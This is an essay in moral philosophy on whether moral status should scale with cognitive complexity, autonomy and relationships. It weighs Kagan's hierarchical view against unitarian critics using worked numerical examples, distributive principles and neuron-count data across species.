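# Whether moral consideration should scale with cognitive complexity, autonomy and relationships

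## What it means for some beings to count more than others

Moral philosophers ask whether a being counts morally at all and, if it does, how much it counts compared with others. They disagree about how much. Some hold that a being counts more when it has more of some valuable feature, such as cognitive complexity, autonomy or relational embeddedness. Cognitive complexity is the richness of a being's mental processing, which can be measured by its abilities or by the physical or computational resources behind them. Autonomy is the capacity to set one's own ends by reflection. It requires more than agency, which is only having preferences or goals and acting on them. Relational embeddedness is the extent to which a being lives in relations of care, dependence or membership with others. Other philosophers hold that equal interests count equally whoever has them, so these features matter only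 when they affect how much good or harm is at stake.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is better to help a person than to help an animal when both would benefit equally. Suppose a person and a dog are injured in a road accident, and a passer-by has a single dose of a painkiller that would work equally well on either. Their pains are equally intense and will last equally long. The passer-by knows neither victim, and the choice will affect nobody else. Peter Singer, who wrote *Animal Liberation*, holds that pains of the same intensity and duration are equally bad in humans and animals, so neither choice is better. Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, considers a very similar case in his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (Brouwer and van der Deijl, 2020) reports that Kagan is inclined to judge it better to help the person,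 even though the same amount of wellbeing is at stake on both sides.

### Standing, interests and welfare

A being has moral standing when it counts morally in its own right. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Moral Status*, explain the idea by comparing persons with things. Someone who destroys a beautiful painting for no reason may well act wrongly, but she wrongs the people with a claim over it, not the painting. Someone who harms a person for no reason wrongs that person. Dogs are a less obvious case. If dogs have moral standing, the harm to a dog is itself a reason not to kick it. Otherwise, every reason not to kick it has to concern someone else, such as the dog's owner.

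Kagan usefully distinguishes moral standing from moral status. A being has moral standing if it counts morally at all, so standing is all or nothing. Its moral status is how, and how much, it counts, which might come in degrees. Many writers use "moral status" for both, which invites confusion.

DeGrazia and Millum build their account on interests. A being has an interest in anything that can make things go better or worse for it, so its interests are roughly the things that raise or lower its welfare. A car has no interests because, although oil makes it run better, nothing goes well or badly *for* the car. On their analysis, a being has moral standing if it has interests and moral agents have obligations, based on those interests, about how they treat it.

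Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Examples include pain, nausea, delight, fear and irritability, but a creature that could feel only pain would still be sentient. DeGrazia and Millum hold that all sentient beings have standing and nothing else does. Kagan thinks agency is enough for standing, even without feeling, but he would hesitate to grant it to a being that could see the colour blue but had no pleasures, pains or preferences. The dispute makes no difference to the passer-by, since the person and the dog have standing on either account.

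How others should treat a being with moral standing depends on one's moral theory. Utilitarians judge actions by the total welfare they produce, and a being has standing for them if its pleasures and pains count toward that total. On most other theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* explains, agents have reasons to act for the being's own sake, and these reasons can conflict with producing the best total. Someone who disregards them not only acts wrongly but also wrongs the being.

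### Three ways a capacity can matter

People have much more foresight than dogs. There are at least three ways a capacity like this could affect what moral agents ought to do.

A being's cognitive complexity, autonomy and relationships could affect how much welfare is at stake. DeGrazia and Millum observe that a cognitively simple animal may have few interests beyond having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. A person also has interests in completing projects, having close relationships and living by her own values, so she loses more by dying. Kagan accepts that someone who gives equal weight to equal interests would still save a drowning person before a drowning mouse, because the person's life generally contains more and better goods. A being's capacity for welfare is how good or bad its life can be, and its welfare range is the difference between the best and worst welfare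 it can have at one time.

Alternatively, foresight could change the moral weight of welfare, which is how much a unit of one being's welfare counts compared with the same unit of another's. The painkiller case isolates this possibility because we stipulate that the amounts of pain are equal. Anyone who still favours the person, and can't point to side effects, special duties or separate claims, must think that a unit of human welfare counts for more.

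Finally, a capacity could change which claims a being has. A patient who can understand a proposed operation has a claim to be asked for her consent. A vet cannot owe a dog the same thing, even if the dog's pain matters as much as the patient's. Claims to a fair share may be another example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a farmer dividing food between his cows and his chickens need not worry about being fair, but someone dividing goods among people must. DeGrazia and Millum similarly tie moral rights to self-awareness. On their view, a being that understands its own life as something like a story has rights that forbid sacrificing it for a greater total good. A being with less awareness of itself over time has rights that are easier to override, and a sentient being with no self-awareness has, to a first approximation, no rights. Comparable pain has the same weight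 in all of these beings.

An example with invented figures shows how stakes differ from status. Suppose that a person stands to lose 100 units of welfare and a dog stands to lose 10. If the two have equal status, the person's claim is 10 times as strong as the dog's. If the person's status is 1 and the dog's is 0.4, multiplying each loss by status gives 100 for the person and 4 for the dog, so the person's claim is 25 times as strong. The calculation assumes that one can measure a person's welfare and a dog's on a single scale.

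| Person's loss | Dog's loss | Person to dog, equal status | Person to dog, dog's status 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 to 2 | 1.25 to 1 |

When the person stands to lose far more than the dog, both methods favour the person, but by different margins. The difference matters when there are many dogs. If the person stands to lose 100 units and each dog 10, it takes 11 dogs to outweigh the person at equal status and 26 at a status of 0.4. With a single dog that stands to lose 10 units, the methods disagree only when the person stands to lose between 4 and 10 units. In that range, the dog gets the help if the two have equal status, but the person does if the dog's status is 0.4.

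The ratio of 25 to 1 may also count one capacity twice. Suppose the dog loses only 10 units because it has no long-term plans for death to cut short, and its status is 0.4 because it cannot make such plans. Its lack of foresight then lowers its claim through both the stakes and the weight. This could be correct if foresight has both effects, but each effect would need its own justification. A more careless version of the mistake starts from a strong feeling that saving the person matters ten times as much as saving the dog. Someone treats this as a status of 0.1, multiplies by the difference in stakes and arrives at 100 to 1, although the feeling may already have reflected that difference.

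### One status or several

Unitarianism is the view that all beings with moral standing have the same moral status, so equal interests count equally. Kagan, who rejects the view, chose the name in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of his book. He avoided "egalitarianism" because philosophers already use that word for the belief that equality is valuable in itself. Unitarians can hold different moral theories. A unitarian utilitarian adds up the pains of animals and people without discounting either, while a unitarian who believes in rights gives innocent animals the same protection against harm as innocent people. Unitarians can still treat a person and a dog differently, since the two usually have different things at stake.

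On the hierarchical view, moral status has degrees, and some beings' interests or rights count for more than others'. Kagan's version puts people above animals and some animals above others, because he thinks the features that give a being moral standing come in degrees. Someone who thinks animals have no standing is neither a unitarian nor a hierarchist in Kagan's sense, because both camps agree that animals count.

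Hierarchists need to explain what lower status means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several possibilities. The same reasons might apply to every being but vary in strength, so that there is a very stringent reason not to kill an adult human, a strong but less stringent one not to kill a dog, and a very weak one not to kill a fish. More circumstances can override a weaker reason. Alternatively, different reasons might apply to different beings, so that there is a presumption against causing a chicken pain but none against killing it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan describes another option, in which one should treat an animal of lower status in whatever way produces the best overall outcome, counting the animal's own good, whereas a being of the highest status has protections that the best overall outcome cannot simply override. A numerical weight such as 0.4 suits only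 the version in which reasons vary in strength, and has no obvious meaning for a chicken that has a claim not to be hurt but no claim not to be killed.

DeGrazia and Millum take a position between the two sides. They weigh comparable interests equally, as unitarians do, but grant rights to only some of the beings whose interests they weigh.

Even the lowest moral status differs from having none. We need a justification for cutting up a being that counts only slightly and throwing it away, but not for doing the same to a fingernail.

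### Full moral status

Full moral status is usually ascribed to ordinary adult humans. It carries the strongest protections and applies equally to all who have it. Many people once denied it to foreigners, racial minorities, women and disabled people, but few now openly deny it on principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three components of this status, but those who use the concept all agree on only one, the presumption against interference.

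This presumption is a very strong reason not to kill the being, experiment on it or directly cause it to suffer, even for the sake of others. Killing one person to save several is normally wrong on this understanding. Some competing considerations carry no weight at all, such as the pleasure a murderer would take in killing, however intense. The presumption can give way in extreme cases, perhaps when a very large number of lives are at stake, but even then there is something to regret.

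Some philosophers add a strong reason to give aid, though it can be overridden in more circumstances than the reason not to kill. Fewer add a strong reason to treat the being fairly, for instance by dividing goods equally among those who would benefit equally. These reasons still allow some kinds of paternalism. A seven-year-old has full moral status on the usual view, but adults may still make some decisions for her.

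Equality among those with full status implies that, where killing is wrong, the victim's age, intelligence, temperament and social circumstances do not affect how wrong it is. McMahan discusses this as the equal wrongness thesis. Killing an old man is as wrong as killing a young one, although the young man loses more years. The number of victims can still matter, and so can a special relationship between killer and victim. McMahan acknowledges that the thesis faces many challenges, and philosophers who accept equal status can disagree about which factors make no difference.

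Special relationships need separate treatment because the reasons that come from moral status apply to every moral agent. An intelligent Martian who met a human child would have the same reason not to kill her as any human stranger. Her father has that reason too, and another because he is her father. It may therefore be worse for him to kill his own child than a stranger's, even though the two children have the same status. So the strength of someone's duty to a being is poor evidence of how much that being counts.

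A reason to treat a being well is not evidence of its moral status if the reason concerns only other people. Kant thought that cruelty to animals could make people cruel to one another. If he was right, people have a good reason to be kind to dogs for the sake of humans, even if dogs have no moral status of their own.

### Scalar and threshold conceptions

If moral status depends on a capacity that some beings have to a greater degree than others, that alone doesn't settle how status varies with the capacity. On a scalar conception, which the philosopher Richard Arneson states in general terms, a higher degree of the capacity brings a higher status. For example, if the capacity is the ability to value things, a being that can recognise many valuable things and act on them has a higher status than one that can recognise only a few.

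On a threshold conception, all beings with enough of the relevant capacity have the same status, however much more of it they have. McMahan, for example, proposes that killing a being above a certain level of psychological capacity is worse than killing one below it, and that differences in capacity above that level do not affect how wrong the killing is. Full moral status is also a threshold notion. The main difficulties with thresholds are deciding where to draw the line and explaining why extra capacity should make no difference above it.

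A capacity can come in degrees even when the status based on it does not, as *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* makes clear. Rationality comes in degrees, whereas the paper classes being alive as all-or-nothing, but a philosopher who grounds status in rationality may still give every sufficiently rational being the same status. A unitarian can also accept a threshold, provided there is only one. Tom Regan, a defender of animal rights, gives the same status to every being he calls the subject of a life, regardless of any further differences. Hybrid views give all persons one equal status and give other beings a lower status that varies with how sentient they are.

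Kagan bases moral status on capacities that vary by small steps, but he expects a workable morality to have only about half a dozen levels of status, because people would make too many mistakes applying a finer scale. He places all ordinary adult humans on the same level.

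## The general argument for degrees of moral status

Kagan's central argument for hierarchy is short and very abstract. It concerns the features that give a being moral standing, whatever those features turn out to be. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* he builds it from two thoughts, which we can set out as premises:

1. The features that ground moral standing come in degrees, so some beings have more of them than others, or have them in a more developed form.
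2. Unless there is some special explanation to the contrary, beings that have more of these features count for more.
3. Therefore, unless there is such an explanation, moral status has degrees.

The argument ranks people, dogs and fish in the order Kagan favours. It also implies that a being whose capacities far exceeded ours would have a higher status, which Kagan finds humbling but acceptable.

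### Whether the grounds of standing come in degrees

Kagan holds that sentience and agency are the basis of moral standing, and both seem to come in degrees. He contrasts a fly, which has minimal agency and perhaps minimal sentience, with a person, whose emotional and intellectual life is much richer.

A unitarian can reply that standing depends on something a being either has or lacks. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, proposes that this could be the capacity to feel any pleasure or pain at all, or having any desires it can act on. A person and a mouse both meet these conditions, and neither meets them more than the other. Alasdair Cochrane, a political theorist who defends the equal worth of sentient animals, similarly treats having interests as all-or-nothing.

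*Misadventures of Sentience* replies to Cochrane that whether a being has interests depends on other capacities, such as memory and the ability to feel pain, which vary between beings. We could therefore say that a being with stronger and more complex interests has interests to a greater degree. The paper adds that a being's worth might still come in degrees even if having interests were all-or-nothing.

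Both descriptions seem accurate. Someone either can or cannot play the piano, and those who can vary in skill. Likewise, a mouse either has feelings or doesn't, and if it does, they may be simpler than a person's. So Kagan's first premise is true, but a status based on these features need not vary with them.

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that anyone who says a being needs enough of some property must justify the amount. The all-or-nothing version has an advantage here, because it draws the line between no feeling and some feeling. That line is easier to justify than a higher one, because nothing can feel good or bad to a being without feeling. It may still be blurred, since nobody knows exactly where feeling begins.

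### Whether having more means counting for more

Kagan claims only that we should expect moral status to rise with capacity unless something prevents it. His half-dozen levels of status are already an exception, since small differences in capacity within a level don't affect status. A unitarian needs a much larger exception, one that keeps status the same from mice to people.

Unitarians hold that standing determines whether a being's gains and losses count, while its capacities determine only how large those gains and losses are. If they are right, a person's greater foresight has no further moral relevance once we have measured her loss. Kagan needs to show that it does. He cannot show this by presuming that having more of a capacity gives a being higher moral status, because unitarians dispute that presumption.

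Some ordinary examples count against the presumption. One ticket gets someone into a concert, but three tickets do not get her closer to the stage. Kagan can answer that the concert hall's rules about tickets are the special explanation. He would then have to say why extra capacity, unlike extra tickets, raises moral status without any further rule. He concedes that a hierarchist must eventually derive degrees of status from a deeper moral theory, such as rule consequentialism, which evaluates moral rules by the results of having them. He does not attempt the derivation, and relies on the claim that only a hierarchical theory gives acceptable answers about particular cases.

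The argument also depends on what grounds standing. Brouwer and van der Deijl hold that only sentience does. If they are right, the argument gives no reason to think that greater agency raises status, because it concerns only the features that ground standing. Kagan would then have to show that people are more sentient than animals in some way that matters apart from their welfare. That would be difficult for simple pains, since it is far from obvious that a person feels a burn more keenly than a dog does.

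### The problem of relevance

Suppose a villain forces us to divide a fixed amount of pain between a person and an animal, both of whom will forget it immediately afterwards. Brouwer and van der Deijl ask why it should matter that the person can appreciate fine art. This ability does not make the pain last longer or feel worse, and because she will forget the pain, it will not reduce her later enjoyment of art.

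The underlying objection is that a property cannot change how much a being's interests count if it has nothing to do with what benefits or harms that being. Lloyd reports a similar complaint from critics of hierarchy. He expects many people to accept that it matters how long a harm lasts, or whether the victim is already worse off than others through no fault of her own, but to be much less comfortable giving the same kind of importance to her cognitive sophistication.

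Hierarchists can reply that the importance of a benefit often depends on factors other than its size. Many philosophers think that a benefit of the same size matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off or who deserves it. If these factors can affect how much a benefit matters, perhaps moral status can too.

This reply works against anyone who thinks that only the size of a benefit matters, but it does not show that status matters too. We can see why someone's claim to help might depend on how badly off she is, or on what she deserves for what she has done. Kagan has no comparably clear account of why an ability to make plans should make a toothache matter more. This seems to me the weakest point in the general argument.

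Brouwer and van der Deijl add a dilemma for consequentialist versions of the hierarchical view. If a capacity increases what a being has at stake, also using it to raise the being's status counts it twice. If it does not affect the stakes, as in the villain case, it seems irrelevant to status. A hierarchist could avoid double counting by basing status on capacities that have no bearing on welfare, but would then find it harder to answer the charge of irrelevance. Kagan suggests that an adequate account should include both the capacity for welfare and the capacity for agency, so he needs to answer both objections.

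It may be easier to show that capacities are relevant to rights. Lloyd describes a view on which it is wrong to inflict pain on a victim unless doing so produces at least *m* times as much pleasure, where *m* is proportional to the victim's status. If *m* is 100 for a person and 5 for a mouse, inflicting 10 units of pain on the person must produce at least 1,000 units of pleasure, while inflicting the same pain on the mouse must produce at least 50. Lloyd, himself a unitarian, thinks this version of hierarchy is initially more promising, because one purpose of rights may be to protect autonomous beings. Someone could therefore accept that rights vary in strength and still deny that a person's pain matters more than an equal pain in a mouse.

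### Wendler's case against status-enhancing properties

The philosopher David Wendler denies that any property raises moral status. In *Degrees of Moral Status* (2023) he examines what he calls two-factor accounts, in which one property gives a being moral standing and another raises its status. For example, sentience might be enough for a being to count, while rationality makes it count for more. Critics have mostly attacked these accounts for what they imply about human beings who lack the status-raising property. Wendler thinks this debate has reached an impasse, so he instead argues that there are no status-raising properties. He bases his argument on two challenges, the problem of relevance and the need for a threshold.

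These challenges apply, for example, to the view that rationality raises moral status. Someone who holds this view but grounds moral standing in sentience has explained why a being matters, and needs a separate reason why reasoning well makes it matter more. If she wants ordinary adults to be equals, she also needs a threshold above which better reasoning no longer raises status, because some adults reason much better than others. Otherwise, a brilliant logician would count for more than her neighbour. She would then have to explain why rationality raises status up to that threshold and no further.

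Wendler's *Life without degrees of moral status* (2023) separately discusses whether it is worse to kill humans than animals, whether pain and suffering are worse in humans, and whether respect applies to humans but not to animals. Separating these questions is sensible. A person's death might be worse than a dog's because she loses more, but it would not follow that her headache is worse than a dog's equally painful one.

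The problem of relevance is less serious for Kagan than for someone who combines sentience with rationality. On his view, the same features give a being standing and raise its status, so he has already explained why they matter. He still has to explain why they affect how much a being counts. He also needs a threshold, since he wants ordinary adults to share one status even though their capacities differ.

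Mikeda (2026), in *When Should We Protect AI?*, a paper about AI systems that might be conscious, tries to avoid Wendler's argument by letting particular obligations vary in strength. She proposes that we have a stronger obligation to prevent a being's suffering if it can suffer in more sophisticated ways, and a stronger obligation to respect its preferences if it is more autonomous. Unitarians can accept much of this, because a being that can suffer more will often have more at stake, and a being with considered preferences has something for others to respect. Her proposal therefore allows obligations to differ in strength without showing that equal interests have unequal weight.

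### The argument from distribution

Kagan's main argument against unitarianism takes a different route. It uses principles about who should benefit, which philosophers developed with people in mind, and extends them to animals. He considers four:

- Equality: it is bad in itself if some are worse off than others.
- Priority: a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.
- Sufficiency: it is especially important to bring everyone up to an adequate level of welfare.
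- Desert: an outcome is better when individuals have the welfare they deserve.

In Brouwer and van der Deijl's reconstruction, the argument begins with the claim that many animals have much lower welfare than people, even when the animals' lives are going relatively well. If these animals have the same status as people, then on any of the four principles their low welfare is a serious moral concern, perhaps more serious than inequality among people. We would then have to spend a great deal to improve the lives of small animals. Kagan gives the example of leaving out expensive cheeses for mice. He finds this conclusion deeply implausible and does not want to reject all four principles, so he rejects unitarianism.

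The claim about low welfare has fairly broad support. According to *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, most plausible theories of welfare suggest that animals differ in their capacity for it. The size of the differences depends on the theory. If friendship and knowledge make a life better in themselves, a mouse's capacity for welfare is probably far below a person's. If only pleasure and pain matter, the gap may be smaller. A unitarian could also judge how well off a being is by what is possible for its kind. A mouse with an excellent life for a mouse would then not be badly off, but it would be harder to explain why we should save a drowning person before a drowning mouse.

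Here is a case with invented numbers. A person has a welfare of 80 and a mouse has a welfare of 4. We can raise either of them by one unit. On the priority view, the value of welfare rises more and more slowly as welfare increases, and we can represent this by taking its square root:

- Raising the person from 80 to 81 adds √81 − √80, or about 0.056.
- Raising the mouse from 4 to 5 adds √5 − √4, or about 0.236.

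The mouse's unit is worth about four times as much as the person's, so a unitarian who accepts this version of the priority view should help the mouse. Now suppose that the mouse has a status of 0.05 and the person has a status of 1. Multiplying the mouse's figure by its status gives 0.012, which is less than the person's figure, so we should help the person. The same is true whenever the mouse's status is below about 0.24.

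The other principles can be adjusted similarly. The table uses the same person and mouse, on the assumption that 50 units of welfare are sufficient for a person and that this person deserves 80.

| Principle | Equal status | Mouse's status 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | The mouse is 76 units worse off | Dividing welfare by status puts both at 80 |
| Priority | The mouse's unit is worth 0.236, the person's 0.056 | The mouse's unit is worth 0.012, the person's 0.056 |
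| Sufficiency | The mouse is 46 units short of enough | The mouse needs only 2.5 and has enough |
| Desert | A blameless mouse also deserves 80 and has 4 | The mouse deserves 4 and has it |

These formulas are illustrations, and Kagan's own proposal is more general. For all four principles, he proposes that an animal has a weaker distributive claim than a person at any given level of wellbeing because its status is lower. In *Hierarchy and the Value of Outcomes*, his book's chapter on this topic, he sketches ways to modify the principles but treats the details as uncertain. He also points out problems for his modified priority view.

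The details are difficult because an adjustment that protects the person under equality can work strongly against her under the priority view. In the table, dividing welfare by status removes the inequality between the person and the mouse. If we make the same change before applying the priority view, one extra unit of welfare raises the mouse's adjusted level from 80 to 100. The square root then rises by about 1.056, which makes the mouse's unit worth about 19 times as much as the person's.

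Multiplying the final figure by status also has an awkward result. Raising a mouse's welfare from 0 to 1 adds 1 point before we adjust for status and 0.05 afterwards, which is less than the 0.056 for raising the person's welfare from 80 to 81. So the well-off person gets the help even when the mouse has no welfare at all, and giving priority to the worse off doesn't change who gets it. A higher status for the mouse would avoid this result, but the mouse would then be helped more often in the cases that troubled Kagan.

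Lower status also doesn't eliminate people's obligations to animals. At a status of 0.05, five mice each rising from 4 to 5 are enough to outweigh the person's gain of one unit. Anyone who could help either five mice or one person would still have to help the mice. Since there are a great many mice, a hierarchist who wants to avoid this conclusion must either assign them a much lower status or explain in some other way why people needn't devote themselves to mice.

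### Whether unitarianism demands too much

Brouwer and van der Deijl find the argument from distribution compelling, but they deny that unitarians must devote large resources to small animals. One of their reasons is that the same money may produce a much larger gain for a person. Suppose that $10 buys either a bed net that protects a person from malaria or an expensive cheese for a mouse. The cheese may be an enormous improvement by a mouse's standards and still add less welfare than the net. Even if the worse off have priority, a large enough gain to someone better off can matter more.

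We can apply their reply to the earlier case. If the mouse gains one unit and the person gains five, the person's gain is worth √85 − √80, or about 0.275, which is more than the mouse's 0.236. The unitarian favours the person as long as she gains more than about 4.3 times as much as the mouse. That seems easy to satisfy when she gets a life-saving net and the mouse gets a piece of cheese.

They also argue that a person's worst states may be worse than anything a mouse can experience, because she can remember past suffering and dread what is coming. If so, a suffering person may have a stronger claim than a mouse, both because she is worse off and because she has more to gain.

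Their reply is weakest against sufficiency, as they acknowledge. Suppose that helping those below the sufficient level always comes first, and that a mouse can never reach that level because its capacity for welfare is too small. The mouse's claim then always takes precedence over the claim of anyone who has enough, however much more that person could gain. A unitarian could set a different level for each species, but she would have to explain why species should determine how much is enough.

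Brouwer and van der Deijl also reply that nobody has a duty to do what she cannot do, and Kagan himself admits that there may not be much people can do to improve wild animals' wellbeing. Leaving cheese out for a mouse might disturb its habitat. People cannot do much to extend its life, and protecting it from danger may harm other animals. Mice also cannot tell anyone which changes they would prefer. People could certainly stop harming animals, but Brouwer and van der Deijl do not think this would be too demanding. They note that Kagan expects his own view, once he has worked it out in detail, to require vegetarianism.

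This is a good reply to the charge that unitarians must reorganise their lives around mice today. It is weaker as a defence of unitarianism in principle, because it depends on human ignorance. If someone discovered a cheap and safe way to make mice much happier, unitarians would then have to reorganise their lives around them.

Brouwer and van der Deijl also find it odd that Kagan objects to demanding theories, because he defended consequentialism against the same charge in an earlier book, *The Limits of Morality*. He argued that people are reluctant to admit how much morality requires of them, and that they should change how they live rather than deny the requirement. If that is a good answer to people who object to the burden of helping strangers, a unitarian can give the same answer to people who object to the burden of helping mice.

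Kagan could respond that someone who thinks we should help the person in the case with the square roots is objecting to the priority given to the mouse. We can help either one without giving anything up, so neither choice is demanding. This is a better objection, but it relies more heavily on a judgement about who should get the unit, which committed unitarians are unlikely to share.

Some other reviewers of Kagan's book see nothing absurd in saying that a mouse's low welfare gives us a reason to help it, and think his reaction may reflect a bias against animals. A unitarian can also explain, without giving animals a lower status, why people should mostly help other people. People know much more about how to help one another, and they often have special obligations to those they live among.

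### Equal welfare at stake

Philosophers who reject all four distributive principles can ignore the argument from distribution. Classical utilitarians, for instance, give no extra weight to the worse off. Kagan thinks they should still accept degrees of status because, in his view, how much a unit of wellbeing adds to the value of an outcome depends on the status of the being who has it.

Kagan supports this with his reaction to cases like the painkiller one, where he favours the person although the stakes are equal. In a version Lloyd discusses, a human being and a mouse have equally painful toothaches, and Kagan judges it more important to relieve the human's.

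Lloyd doubts that the stakes are equal. A toothache keeps a person from working, enjoying her friends' company or concentrating on a book. A mouse with the same pain has fewer valuable activities to lose. Lloyd agrees that we should relieve the person, but thinks we are responding to these additional losses. Kagan admits that he cannot construct a case in which we could be completely confident that the person and the animal have the same amount of wellbeing at stake.

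Lloyd describes a case in which a person who is walking along, doing nothing in particular, stubs her toe, and so does a dog. Both pains are brief and equally intense. Neither the person nor the dog expected the pain, and both forget it at once. Lloyd judges that the person's pain matters no more than the dog's, and that if the dog's pain were slightly worse, he would prevent it first. Kagan agreed when Lloyd first described the case to him, but later told Lloyd he was inclined to think that the person's pain does count for more, although this intuition was weaker than the one about toothaches.

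The weaker intuition suggests that hidden stakes explain at least part of the reaction to the toothaches. As Lloyd accepts, it does not refute every hierarchical view, because status might make almost no difference to tiny harms and a large difference to serious ones. He considers one formula in which the badness of a pain is a number slightly above 1, raised to the power of the victim's status times the amount of pain. If the number is 1.01, the person's status is 1 and the dog's is 0.4, a pain of 1 unit scores 1.010 for the person and 1.004 for the dog, while a pain of 500 units scores about 145 for the person and 7 for the dog. To test this formula, we would need a case in which both pains are severe and nothing else is at stake, which is very hard to imagine.

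### Hierarchy and the present treatment of animals

Kagan worries that readers will take his view as an excuse for the way people treat animals now. He calls that treatment a "moral horror of unspeakable proportions" and says that nothing in his view justifies it. He thinks animals count for less than people, but for far more than people ordinarily acknowledge. He admits that unitarians can condemn current practices more easily, and that his book does not contain the hierarchical arguments needed to condemn those practices. Those arguments would require a much more detailed theory than he has.

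A simple calculation shows how a hierarchist could object to factory farming. Suppose that a pig loses 100 units of welfare on a factory farm, and that the people who eat it gain a total of 1 unit more than they would from eating something else. If a person's status is 1 and the pig's is 0.05, the pig's loss counts for 5, five times the gain. The gain outweighs the loss only if the pig's status is below 0.01.

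Kagan's two premises do not rule out a figure that low. They imply at most that a pig has a lower status than a person, so a defender of factory farming could accept both and set the pig's status at 0.005. To reject that number, Kagan needs an argument about how steeply status falls as capacities diminish.

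## Cognitive complexity as a reason to count more

A hierarchist has to say what she is measuring to defend one figure for a pig's moral status over another. Jones observes in *Animal Cognition and Moral Status* that people commonly believe more intelligent beings have higher moral status, but most struggle to say which capacities raise it, by how much, or why. This is hard partly because "cognitive complexity" can mean sophisticated abilities, rich or abundant experience, or a large amount of processing, and an argument that works for one of these may fail for the others.

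### Abilities, experience and processing

The relevant abilities include recognising oneself, planning and using language. Experience is what a being feels and perceives, which may be more or less detailed. Processing is the physical or computational activity behind both, and people measure it by counting neurons, connections or calculations.

More processing does not always bring greater abilities. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but according to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*, elephants do less well than chimpanzees at recognising themselves in mirrors and using tools. Crows have much smaller brains than many mammals, yet the *NSF Workshop Report* describes their cognitive abilities as comparable to those of some primates. This is partly because their neurons are small and tightly packed. *Bird brains* reports that the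 brains of songbirds and parrots contain about twice as many neurons as primate brains of similar size. But bees can do surprisingly sophisticated things with very few neurons.

Cognitive abilities and experience can also occur separately. A discussion from the Oxford Uehiro Centre describes a hypothetical computer-based mind that is self-conscious and cognitively sophisticated but has no experiences. Someone in the worst minutes of a migraine may feel a great deal while being unable to plan or hold a conversation. A computer that forecasts the weather performs an enormous number of calculations, but this gives us no reason to think that it feels anything.

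### Self-awareness and the right to life

The best case for the importance of abilities concerns killing. In a 1972 article on abortion and infanticide, the philosopher Michael Tooley argued that only self-aware beings have a right to life. In outline, his argument is:

1. A being has a right to something only if it is able to want that thing.
2. A being can want to go on existing only if it has a concept of itself as something that lasts through time and has experiences.
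3. Therefore, only a being with such a concept has a right to life.

Tooley adjusts the first premise so that people keep their rights while asleep. A sleeping woman has no conscious wish to go on living, but under the adjusted premise she keeps her rights because she would have that wish if she were awake.

McMahan also gives self-awareness a central role. He uses "person" for any being with a complex enough mental life, including self-consciousness, and holds that killing a person fails to respect her worth in a way that killing a simpler animal does not. To support the focus on abilities, he imagines a chimpanzee, which Jones calls the "Superchimp", that gains the cognitive capacities of a human person through gene therapy. It seems entitled to the same moral status as a person, even though typical chimpanzees lack those capacities. If so, a being's own abilities matter more than its species.

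Tooley's first premise is the most open to doubt. A vaccine is good for a dog even though the dog has no concept of a vaccine and cannot want one. If rights protect whatever is good for a being, a dog could have a right to continued life without being able to think about its future. Tooley's defenders can reply that rights protect something more specific, namely a being's control over what happens to it. This view is reasonable, but it rests on autonomy at least as much as on self-awareness.

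Even if Tooley's argument succeeds, it does not show that a self-aware being's pain matters more. A dog with a burnt paw can want the pain to stop without having any concept of itself as lasting through time, so by Tooley's reasoning it could have a right not to suffer. He accepts that a kitten can have a right not to be tortured without having a right to life.

### Whether experience comes in degrees

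If a being matters because it has feelings, a being with more feeling plausibly matters more, though this depends on what "more feeling" means.

Greater cognitive complexity could mean more detailed experience. Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes two people eating fresh blueberries. They enjoy the fruit equally, but one notices far subtler differences in taste and texture. On a hedonistic view, which says that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, the extra detail adds no value because the pleasure is the same.

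A being could instead make finer distinctions between better and worse feelings. The philosopher Henry Shevlin suggests two ways this could work. Suppose a simple animal can feel only three things, scored as −10, 0 and 10. On his compression account, a more complex animal might have 21 possible feelings, one for each whole number from −10 to 10. It can tell a mild ache from a moderate one, but its worst pain is no worse than the simple animal's. On his expansion account, the additional feelings stretch the scale, perhaps from −50 to 50, so the more complex animal can suffer and enjoy more. Shriver finds no particular reason to prefer the expansion account. Finer distinctions need not widen the range of feelings, just as a thermometer marked in tenths of a degree need not cover a wider range of temperatures than one marked in whole degrees.

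Consciousness itself may have degrees. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda Draft 3* asks whether pains of the same intensity could differ in how conscious they are. Falling asleep seems to show that they could, since consciousness appears to fade gradually. But in *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) points out that the character of a person's experience also changes as she falls asleep. Her awareness becomes more fragmented, and the fragments become briefer and more diffuse. So it is not obvious that she has the same experience to a lower degree.

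It is also unclear what a less conscious pain would lack if it were equally intense. If it bothers the sufferer less, less welfare is at stake, and a unitarian already counts it for less. If it bothers her just as much, we still need a reason to discount it.

### The case for counting neurons

People who give moral weight to neuron counts use them as a proxy for something harder to measure, since very few people think neurons matter morally in themselves. Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears, for example, suggest that neuron counts might help estimate how much wellbeing different species are capable of, just as economists use consumption to estimate how well off people are. In a draft of his book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill proposed weighting animals' interests by neuron count as "a very rough heuristic".

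Neuron counts have the advantage that researchers can measure them, which they cannot yet do for a pig's capacity for suffering. Neuron counts also rank many familiar animals in the order most people would expect, with humans first, followed by chimpanzees, dogs, chickens and fruit flies. A brain surely also needs some minimum number of neurons to feel pain, since it has to represent the body, register how bad the damage is and influence behaviour.

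Here are the numbers for a few species:

| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex | Whole brain (human = 1) | Cortex (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | 3.0 | 0.34 |
| Human | 86 billion | 16.3 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Giraffe | 11.2 billion | 1.67 billion | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Pig | 2.2 billion | 0.29 billion | 0.026 | 0.018 |
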